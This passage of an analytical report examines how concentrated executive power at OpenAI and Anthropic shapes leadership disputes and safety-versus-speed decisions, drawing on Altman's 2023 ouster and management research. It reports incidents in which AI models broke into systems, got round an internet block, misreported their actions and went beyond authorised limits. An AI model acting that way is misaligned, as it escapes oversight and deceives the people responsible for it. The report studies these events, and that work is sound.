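Sutskever took some of the claims in his memo from Murati, so the memo and her testimony count as a single source for those claims. Stronger support comes from Toner and McCauley, who described their own dealings with Altman, and from Sutskever's account of what Altman told him personally.

### Five days in November

The board voted to dismiss Altman on November 16. It announced the decision the next day, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned in protest, although the board wanted him to stay at the company. The board had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors, according to Fortune (2023).

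Executives soon pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, including Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. At one meeting, she and others told the board that the executives would quit unless it explained the decision or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Secrecy had helped the directors prepare the dismissal, but it now left them unable to defend it. In Mowshowitz's reading of Hagey, they kept quiet largely to protect Murati as their source, but they hadn't explained their reasons to her either.

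That weekend, the remaining directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

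Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. The following day, about 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2023). Their letter demanded Altman's reinstatement, and Murati and Sutskever signed it. By then the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On November 21, the board reached an agreement for Altman's return, which Shear welcomed.

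D'Angelo stayed on the new three-member board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman didn't immediately get his seat back. Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer.

### How staff and Microsoft overruled the board

Neither investors nor employees could legally reverse the dismissal, but OpenAI needed its researchers to build models and outside money to pay for computers. Microsoft had pledged to invest $13 billion.

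A researcher who resigns alone gives up a job and achieves very little. Microsoft's plan gave the staff a credible place to go together, which made a mass resignation less risky for them and more threatening to the board. The directors had to choose between taking Altman back and keeping control of a company that might have almost no staff left. Employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

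The threat could succeed only if the directors cared more about keeping the company together than about keeping Altman out. Sutskever testified that executives told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A board united behind that position would have been much harder to threaten, but Sutskever disagreed. He said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. He held OpenAI shares but said he had not been worried about losing them.

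It is less clear what the letter shows about Altman's leadership. Support from nearly everyone would have been unlikely if the infighting described in the memo had reached every team. But most employees had no contact with the disputes between executives, and the board hadn't told them what it objected to. Some may have signed to protect their shares or because their colleagues did. Murati and Sutskever signed even though they had accused Altman of deceiving people, so a signature didn't necessarily mean that the signer trusted him.

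McCauley also testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup". This evidence is second-hand. Even if the reports are accurate, a chief executive who believed he had been wrongly dismissed might well have called his colleagues.

### Altman's defence and the outside review

On the stand in May 2026, Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. He said he had not been trying to deceive the board, attributed the trouble to misunderstandings and criticised how the directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was unaware of some specific accusations, which supports the complaint that the board had never given him a proper chance to respond but doesn't answer the accusations.

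The independent evidence most favourable to Altman comes from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary published by OpenAI in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman address their concerns. It concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

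The review also supported the old board in some respects. WilmerHale found that the announcement of November 17 accurately described the board's reasons and that the directors had believed the dismissal would ease internal management problems. Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). These findings confirm that the directors sincerely distrusted Altman, but not that he had misled them, and the published summary contains no verdict on the individual allegations.

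OpenAI never published the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. California Insider reported that, at the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about making his return conditional on removing the old board and vetting the new one with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers' independence. Still, people outside the company can't rely on the review to settle the dispute about candour, because its evidence remains private.

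WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding can be reconciled with the directors' complaints about safety approvals, since they may have objected to receiving false information about a review without believing that the product was dangerous. On this account, the dispute was mainly about whether they could rely on Altman.

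The trial also left open whether Altman had deceived his colleagues. Musk had accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, so the 2023 dismissal was only part of the evidence. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

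Both witnesses, Murati and Sutskever, now run companies that compete with OpenAI, but Sutskever also confirmed that he still owned a stake in it worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman therefore went against a large financial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. Murati in a sense testified against herself when she acknowledged wanting Altman to remain chief executive even though she had helped to build the case against him. Field argues in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026) that messages Murati exchanged at the time "mostly confuse her own story".

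### Dominance, inexperience or unclear authority

The causal claim fits several parts of the episode. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, pitted executives against one another and undermined her role. According to Reuters, she and Sutskever discussed removing him "for a long time", and Sutskever waited for a safer board before acting. This resembles the vice-presidents' secret meetings at Alpha, the microcomputer firm. McCauley also testified that people had told the directors about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, though her account was second-hand.

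Altman may also have used his position to stop complaints from reaching the board. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, after Murati criticised his management, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Sutskever called this "subtle retaliation" in his memo. But a manager might also do this to have a witness after a serious complaint. Sutskever never asked the head of human resources what had happened.

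This explanation is weakened by the many complaints that describe a leader who avoided decisions. Before Dario Amodei left OpenAI, he had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired, according to the memo. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms. Altman also allegedly promised Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, that each could set the company's research direction. OpenAI lost months of work to the dispute, according to Mowshowitz. A dominant chief executive has less need to promise two people the same job. Altman may have had that power and been reluctant to use it, but then the problem wasn't simply that one person was deciding everything.

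The directors' inexperience best explains why the dismissal failed. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He also hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. Nadella called the board's handling of it "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about its reasons, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. A more experienced board would probably have interviewed the people named in the memo, found an interim chief executive committed to the decision, and prepared an explanation for staff and investors.

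But executives had been collecting complaints for a long time, which inexperience at the end of 2023 can't explain. Rivalry among them explains more. Amodei had wanted Brockman gone, Sutskever and Pachocki competed over research, and Murati supplied material against both Altman and Brockman. Any of them could have been ambitious under a different chief executive. The evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the rivalry Altman created and how much he merely failed to control, particularly since so much of that evidence comes from the rivals.

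Unclear authority explains many of these quarrels, even if nobody was unusually ambitious or dishonest. Brockman's position is the clearest example. He chaired the board that supervised Altman and, according to Mowshowitz, reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed. When Altman returned, he told staff that he and Brockman were "partners in running this company" and admitted that they had "never quite figured out" how to show this on the organisation chart, according to the messages he and Taylor sent to the company. Murati was therefore expected to manage someone whom her own boss treated as an equal.

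The confusion extended to research, where two people believed they had the same authority, and to safety, where executives disagreed about whether a model needed a review. Clear rules might have prevented some of these disputes even with Altman in charge, which supports the rival claim that conflict falls when everyone knows who will decide. That claim explains the directors' complaints much less well, because Altman could have told them about the startup fund and reported the safety committee's decisions correctly without clearer rules.

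Dominance is also hard to separate from unclear authority, because Altman was the person best placed to define everyone's role. A leader may keep roles vague so that colleagues who are unsure of their authority keep needing his support, or because he dislikes disappointing people. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the executives' complaints as about a "conflict-averse" style, which fits the second explanation better, but no document or testimony establishes Altman's motive. The difference matters because sharing power more widely would help with a domineering leader but could make matters worse under one who already leaves decisions unsettled.

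The conflict in turn increased Altman's power. Murati, Sutskever and most of the directors who had opposed him eventually left, while he remained and could point to a failed attempt to remove him. Mowshowitz concludes that Altman now effectively controls the company, even though its board can still legally dismiss him.

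## How concentrated power affects disputes over safety and speed

Some disputes at AI developers have been about product safety or the pace of development, though the law firm that reviewed Altman's 2023 dismissal concluded that such worries did not cause it. A dominant leader might cause such a dispute by favouring one side, end it with a decision that everyone accepts, or hide it by making people afraid to argue. If the leader has settled the dispute, the losing side will probably have gone along with the decision. A hidden dispute is more likely to come out all at once, in resignations and leaks.

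### Disagreement about the work and about people

The harm from hiding a dispute depends partly on whether arguing would have helped. Management researchers long hoped that disagreement about the work would help teams by bringing out information, and that only personal conflict would hurt them. Yuan, Yin and Sun tested this in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* by combining 268 samples of teams, more than twice as many as the last large review in 2012. They calculated how four kinds of conflict correlate with team performance.

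| What team members disagree about | Samples | Average correlation with performance | Range covering 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content and goals of the work | 211 | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
| Personal matters | 204 | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| Who should do what, and how | 40 | −0.33 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Rank and influence in the team | 15 | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

Disagreement about the work went with slightly worse performance on average, but the average hides a lot. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread that Yuan and colleagues estimated, the correlation is positive in nearly 40% of settings. For disputes over rank, the figure is about 1%. (The average itself has moved around. A 2003 review put it at −0.23 and the 2012 review at −0.01.)

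Disagreement about the work did more damage in samples where it occurred alongside personal conflict, and the two often occur together. An argument over whether a model is ready for release can easily become an argument over whether the head of safety is obstructive, or over who gets to decide. A leader who keeps people on the original question probably helps the company. A leader might also reduce fights over rank by making everyone's position clear, or increase them by letting executives compete for attention, as Eisenhardt and Bourgeois thought dominant chief executives did.

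Yuan and colleagues did not compare dominant leaders with others, so their results don't show which of these happens. They also relied only on team members' reports of conflict, which can miss hidden disagreement like that at Alpha. Some of the negative correlation may exist because failure makes teams quarrel, since the correlation was weaker when researchers measured performance later than conflict. The results for top management teams did not differ noticeably from those for other teams.

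A larger problem is that these are measures of performance, not safety. A team that argues for a month about a dangerous model and misses its deadline would score badly on most of them, even if the month was well spent.

### The argument that dominance favours speed

If a dominant leader does affect these disputes, the effect might run consistently in one direction. The argument that it favours speed has four steps:

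1. The leader's favour decides who gets resources, such as computing power, staff and promotions.
2. Evidence that a model is dangerous is uncertain, and specialists well below the leader hold most of it.
3. Specialists who depend on the leader's favour soften that evidence.
4. Decisions therefore lean towards speed.

Computing power is the resource that matters most in these disputes. A safety team needs many chips to study a large model, and the chips it uses can't train the next model or serve customers. A chief executive's favour may still matter less than it seems, because an executive who has to pay for data centres can't give a favourite team chips that customers need. A safety team would face the same shortage under a committee, but if executives shared power, a team that one of them turned down could ask another.

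Two points weaken the claim that specialists hold the evidence, though neither fully refutes it. First, many leaders already believe their product is dangerous. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that concern at AI developers rises with seniority. Second, some of the most alarming evidence of 2026 came from break-ins at other companies, which no subordinate could have kept quiet for long. But a chief executive may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and still not know whether a strange result in last week's tests was a fluke.

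The research on flattery and the Nokia interviews suggest that specialists often soften what they report. The best reason to doubt this at AI developers is that good researchers are extremely scarce, which gives them bargaining power and little reason to flatter anyone. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. Brockman dropped a planned political donation after some researchers openly criticised the group it was for. However, Curi describes a small elite, and the person who runs a safety test may not belong to it. Specialists may also exaggerate dangers, as the cautious researcher in the earlier release example had reason to do.

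Even if every specialist softened the evidence, decisions wouldn't necessarily favor speed. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Testers find something worrying in 8 of the dangerous models and in 10 of the 90 safe ones. If they report everything, the leader gets 18 warnings, delays those models and releases 2 dangerous ones. If they report only half of their concerns, the leader gets 9 warnings, 4 of them about dangerous models, and releases 6 dangerous ones.

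Knowing that the testers are holding back doesn't help the leader much. A model without a warning now has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous (6 in 91), compared with 2.4% (2 in 82) under full reporting. A leader who will accept a 10% risk releases it either way, but one who accepts at most 5% would no longer release anything, because even a model without a warning is now too risky. When subordinates stay silent, a leader who releases unless someone objects therefore moves faster, while one who wants proof of safety first moves more slowly.

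So the argument must also assume that the leader already leans towards speed. Under a leader who prizes caution, people who want the leader's favour have a motive to exaggerate dangers, and a researcher might hesitate to report that an expensive safeguard is unnecessary. Concentrated power would then amplify whatever the leader already wants, whether that is speed or caution.

### Competition as the rival explanation

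A sceptic could still argue that leaders hardly matter, because competition and revenue push every developer towards speed. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* interviewed more than 20 researchers, investors, academics and policy specialists about the strains at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of them thought that rapid progress and competition were making developers more likely to cut back on safety measures, according to *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Governments add to the pressure. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that China wouldn't pause.

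The two companies' own rules are better evidence than interviews. Murgia reports in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that Anthropic weakened a pledge in 2026 to halt or withhold models whose safety it couldn't guarantee in advance. Its reasons included competition and a lack of faith in promises that only one company makes. According to AiNews, OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Power is structured differently at the two companies in law and probably in practice, yet both let competitors' actions influence their safety rules.

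Every AI developer faces competitive pressure, so competition alone can't explain why some give in to that pressure more than others. Concentrated executive power may also have an effect. A dispute is evidence of that effect only if its outcome depended on one person's power to overrule everyone else, and not merely on the company being in a hurry.

### The departure of Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and have said safety was the reason. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders for a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by To Vima. They found that safety was one reason, along with quarrels over power and credit.

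Some of the disagreements were about how to handle a dangerous technology. In 2017, Brockman had the idea of selling human-level AI to governments, and when Amodei asked which ones, he named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason and considered quitting. The two had also argued in 2016, when Brockman wanted to tell all Americans what was coming and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman came to see this as a basic difference between the two companies.

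Most of the fights in the account, however, were about who would be in charge of what. Amodei agreed to stay in 2018 if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not run the laboratory. Altman promised, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if he did a bad job. When Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Altman lobbied for him. Daniela Amodei, who co-led the project, offered to step down rather than accept this, and Altman gave way.

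At one meeting, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. He said another executive had told him so. Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it.

By the end of 2020, Dario Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. Altman visited him at home but failed to change his mind. In his last weeks there, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell AI products with companies that work for the public good, and recommended a mix of 25% the first and 75% the second. Then he, his sister and nearly a dozen others left.

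These events fit the causal claim poorly because Altman made promises to both sides and lost an argument with a project leader. His later promises to Sutskever and Pachocki also fit it poorly. Hagey and Jin's account seems closer to the rival claim, which describes a company where nobody settles anything. It still shows how a dispute over safety can become inseparable from disputes over rank and tasks, the kinds of conflict that Yuan and colleagues found most reliably harmful.

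The departure ended the dispute inside OpenAI by removing one side of it, and it also created OpenAI's main competitor. Murgia links the race between the two companies to this split. Leadership and competition therefore overlap as explanations for why both companies hurry, since part of the competition between them began as a leadership quarrel at OpenAI.

### Computing power for the superalignment team

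In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

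Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The promise was open to dispute because it didn't specify how much computing power the team would get each year. OpenAI could have intended to provide most of it near the end, although it then broke up the team that was supposed to use it.

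OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team is the best available example of leaders deciding a dispute over safety and speed through resources rather than argument. A team without chips falls behind, so OpenAI could give superalignment lower priority without announcing it. Sutskever's break with Altman may also have played a part, since he was the team's most senior backer and had turned against Altman only six months before the team broke up.

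But the same chips were in great demand for ChatGPT, which would have put pressure on any chief executive, and Kahn's sources attributed the refusals to executives below Altman. The specialists also didn't soften their views. Leike complained to his superiors and then to the public, and he joined Anthropic within weeks. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in *Fortune* that distrust of Altman may have been helping OpenAI's competitors recruit at the time. Researchers who can leave don't need to stay silent, but once they leave, they have no part in the company's later decisions on computing power.

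### Leaders who ordered delays

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, which is awkward for an argument that predicts a lean towards speed.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. On August 7, it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That meant Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also kept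 its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI made a real sacrifice by holding back its most worrying models, but it used most of the freed computing power for other models. According to company figures reported by 凤凰网, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after August 7, while other models received 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the cut. If these two groups cover all of OpenAI's computing power, Astra-class models had previously used about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

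OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice on September 28, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Part of the dilemma, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, was that making a model more persistent with hard tasks could also make it more likely to overstep. OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, so in this case unwelcome evidence reached decision-makers, who acted on it.

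On September 20, a model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours longer, according to Mint. Under the company's August rules, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most serious alerts. Staff may have been unsure what they were seeing, reluctant to stop an expensive run, or slow. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

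OpenAI's leaders formally decide whether to release a model. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Altman publicly defended the August pause, saying OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work. His defense shows that he was at least a willing participant, but not whether he overruled anyone who wanted to go faster or gave in to people who wanted to slow down.

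There is good reason to think that staff pushed him to pause. More than 1,100 employees of four developers had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if needed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of the letter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Some sceptics, however, say that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay their stock-market listings and used safety as an excuse, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

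Anthropic at first took the opposite position, saying in mid-August that with the safeguards in its 186-page safety report, it had no need to pause its most capable models. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one of them, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The company also said that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

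The two companies distribute power differently but reacted to similar accidents in much the same way, which suggests that the accidents mattered more than who was in charge. But the companies may have been watching each other, so this is weaker evidence than two independent cases would be.

Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that developers need predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. His complaint is relevant to concentrated power because a developer without a binding rule depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time, and a leader who ordered one delay can refuse the next.

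### Resignations at a developer founded on safety

If these disputes arose mainly from dominant leaders who prefer speed, Anthropic should have fewer of them than OpenAI. For some years it did seem to have fewer in public. But Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Sharma's letter was mostly about the state of the world, but also mentioned how hard it was to make the organisation's principles really guide its actions.

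Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In Coxon's view, OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were trying to win the race because they trusted nobody else to. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict.

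eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told *WIRED* that Anthropic was by far the more responsible of the two companies and wasn't currently cutting corners, but that competition could eventually force even a careful company to take greater risks. Coxon thus gave the same explanation as the sceptic and did not blame Dario Amodei's power. Coxon had worked under both chief executives and no longer needed the approval of either.

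The reaction inside Anthropic also counts against the idea that the company silences people. Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly endorsed some of Coxon's claims and kept their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Two senior researchers would be unlikely to speak this openly on social media if their employer severely punished bad news. However, their positions may be unusually secure, and junior colleagues may feel less free to speak.

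Much of the dispute over safety and speed had taken place in private. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees of AI companies. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had said publicly "what we've all been saying". Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed the resignation, many of them in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Concentrated executive power doesn't explain this pattern well, because staff talked privately at companies where power is arranged very differently, including Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements, loyalty and the approaching stock-market listings could all have kept the argument private. Some employees then went to top executives and urged a pause. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors, according to two people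 who attended.

According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", a complaint about OpenAI itself rather than the race. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The word "broken" alone can't support a claim about Altman's power, because it could equally mean that staff fear him, that managers are careless, that deadlines are impossible or that nobody consults safety staff.

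Complaints about executives in general increased that autumn. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates about unreleased models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority, unless executives worry about AI in general but underrate the problems of their own models. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The employees were mostly predicting what executives would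 do under greater pressure, but two months earlier OpenAI's executives had shelved a model that was nearly due out.

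## The case for central authority

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause some of their work in 2026 because somebody had the authority to order it. At a company where nobody has that authority, a model may be released while the people who want to stop are still arguing for a pause. Defenders of a strong chief executive argue that one person can make most big decisions faster than a group and can make separate units work together. They also say that everyone knows whom to blame, and that executives have less reason to fight over who is in charge.

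### Speed

A chief executive who can ignore objections should decide quickly. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) checked this at eight microcomputer firms, six of which also appear in the study of politics. Eisenhardt timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting, to the commitment to act. Four firms took six weeks to four months, and the other four took six to 18 months.

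Speed had no visible link with how centralised power was, as some autocrats were fast and others were slow. In Eisenhardt's later account, Alpha's president worked alone on a single product idea for most of a year. His team rejected it when they saw it, and with the annual meeting less than a month away, he chose another product that nobody had seriously analysed. Eisenhardt's explanation is that authority doesn't remove anxiety, overwork or a lack of information, and that a dominant leader's isolation may make all three worse.

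But the slowest firm, Presidential, ran on consensus, which its head of research said "essentially gave everyone veto power". Its executives argued for a year over whether to develop a product with an American partner, and decided only after several opponents had left the company.

The fast firms all followed the "consensus with qualification" approach described earlier, in which the chief executive decides only if the team can't agree. They also used more information than the slow firms, mostly current figures on orders, cash and engineering schedules rather than long-range forecasts. And they considered several options at once. While negotiating its alliance, Zap also pursued a share offering, bank loans, venture capital and other partners, so when its preferred partner dropped out, the president quickly signed with the second choice. The chief executives of the fast firms relied heavily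 on one or two experienced advisers. Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable on his team, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years.

This supports giving someone the last word, which is a much weaker conclusion than that one person should decide alone. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt (1988), in *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, reached a similar view after studying four microcomputer firms. The successful firms had both a powerful, decisive chief executive and a powerful top team. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt call this a paradox, but it's only puzzling if giving one person more power must leave others with less.

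(These studies come from overlapping fieldwork in one industry, so they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Eisenhardt also calls the link between speed and performance tenuous.)

At an AI developer, current information would include last night's test results. If the chief executive frightens the testers, those results may arrive late, and the executive would then lose some of the speed that central authority provides.

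### Powerful leaders in a crisis

Deciding quickly helps little if the decision is bad. Adams and colleagues found that where a founder was chief executive, monthly stock returns differed about 18.5% more from what the market's movements predicted. Returns at these firms were also about 22% more volatile over time. Power had most of its effect in industries that give managers a lot of discretion, and AI is surely one of those. The results for average performance were mixed. Founder-led firms did better, but firms where the chief executive was the only manager on the board earned less on their assets.

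Adams and colleagues based their hypothesis on work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who showed that groups whose members must agree reject more projects, both bad and good. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies can tolerate a few powerful leaders who make terrible decisions, because others will make brilliant ones. The public can't spread its risk over a handful of frontier AI developers if one developer's worst mistake could harm everyone. This is a reason to worry about concentrated power even if such power does no harm on average. However, the argument depends on safety varying in the same way as stock returns, which nobody has tested.

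The defence may not hold even in emergencies, when delay does the most harm. Han, Nanda and Silveri (2016), in *CEO Power and Firm Performance under Pressure*, studied American firms between 1992 and 2012 and identified 66 years, across 31 industries, in which an industry's total sales fell by at least 5%. They scored each chief executive's power on seven indicators, including pay relative to other executives, tenure and share ownership. In innovative firms and in competitive industries, companies with powerful chief executives did significantly worse than others in these downturns and no better in upturns.

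This is fairly damaging to the argument from speed, since a downturn across a whole industry isn't one leader's fault. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that bold leaders' successes make up for their failures. Han and colleagues also tried to correct for existing differences, including unmeasured ones, between firms with powerful chief executives and other firms. But they studied firm value, and a fall in sales isn't much like a model escaping its test environment.

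When the chemicals company DuPont was losing money in the slump of 1920–21, one senior manager called for a "dictator" with full power over staff, while another wanted to give more power to the separate businesses. DuPont chose the second approach after months of debate, during which its losses grew. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) uses the recession that began in 2008 to test which approach generally works better in a crisis.

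In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers in ten countries how much they could invest without permission and who decided on hiring, sales and new products. Aghion and colleagues compared later sales at 1,330 of these firms. In industries whose exports fell, sales dropped by 8.2% a year at decentralised firms and 11.8% at centralised ones. In other industries there was almost no gap. A sample of about 8,800 American plants gave nearly the same result. The likely reason is that people at the plant know things headquarters doesn't, which matters more when conditions change quickly.

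The study is about how power is divided between headquarters and plants, not between a chief executive and the other executives. The two divisions can differ, since a dominant founder could leave plants alone while a committee of equals could control every purchase. So we can't infer from the result who should run an AI developer, but it undermines the assumption that a crisis automatically calls for more control from the top.

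### Coordination between units

Local knowledge doesn't tell a manager what another manager is about to do, which makes coordination a better argument for central authority than speed. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, analysed a company with two divisions. Each division's manager knows that division's own conditions, θ₁ or θ₂. Somebody must then choose a decision for each division, d₁ and d₂. The first division's loss is

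(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ·(d₁ − d₂)²

and the second's has the same form. The first term is the cost of a decision that doesn't suit the division, and the second is the cost of two decisions that don't fit together. The number δ says how much fitting together matters. Each manager gives a weight λ to their own division and 1 − λ to the other, so λ is 0.5 for a perfectly fair-minded manager and 1 for a completely selfish one. Headquarters cares about both divisions equally but has to rely on what the managers tell it, and they have a reason to exaggerate, like the cautious researcher in the release example.

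Managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because their goals are closer to those of headquarters than to each other's. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters increasingly imposes a compromise regardless of what they report, and they exaggerate more to compensate. When two managers make their own decisions, they instead exaggerate less and pay more attention to each other as coordination becomes more important, because a mismatch would hurt them both.

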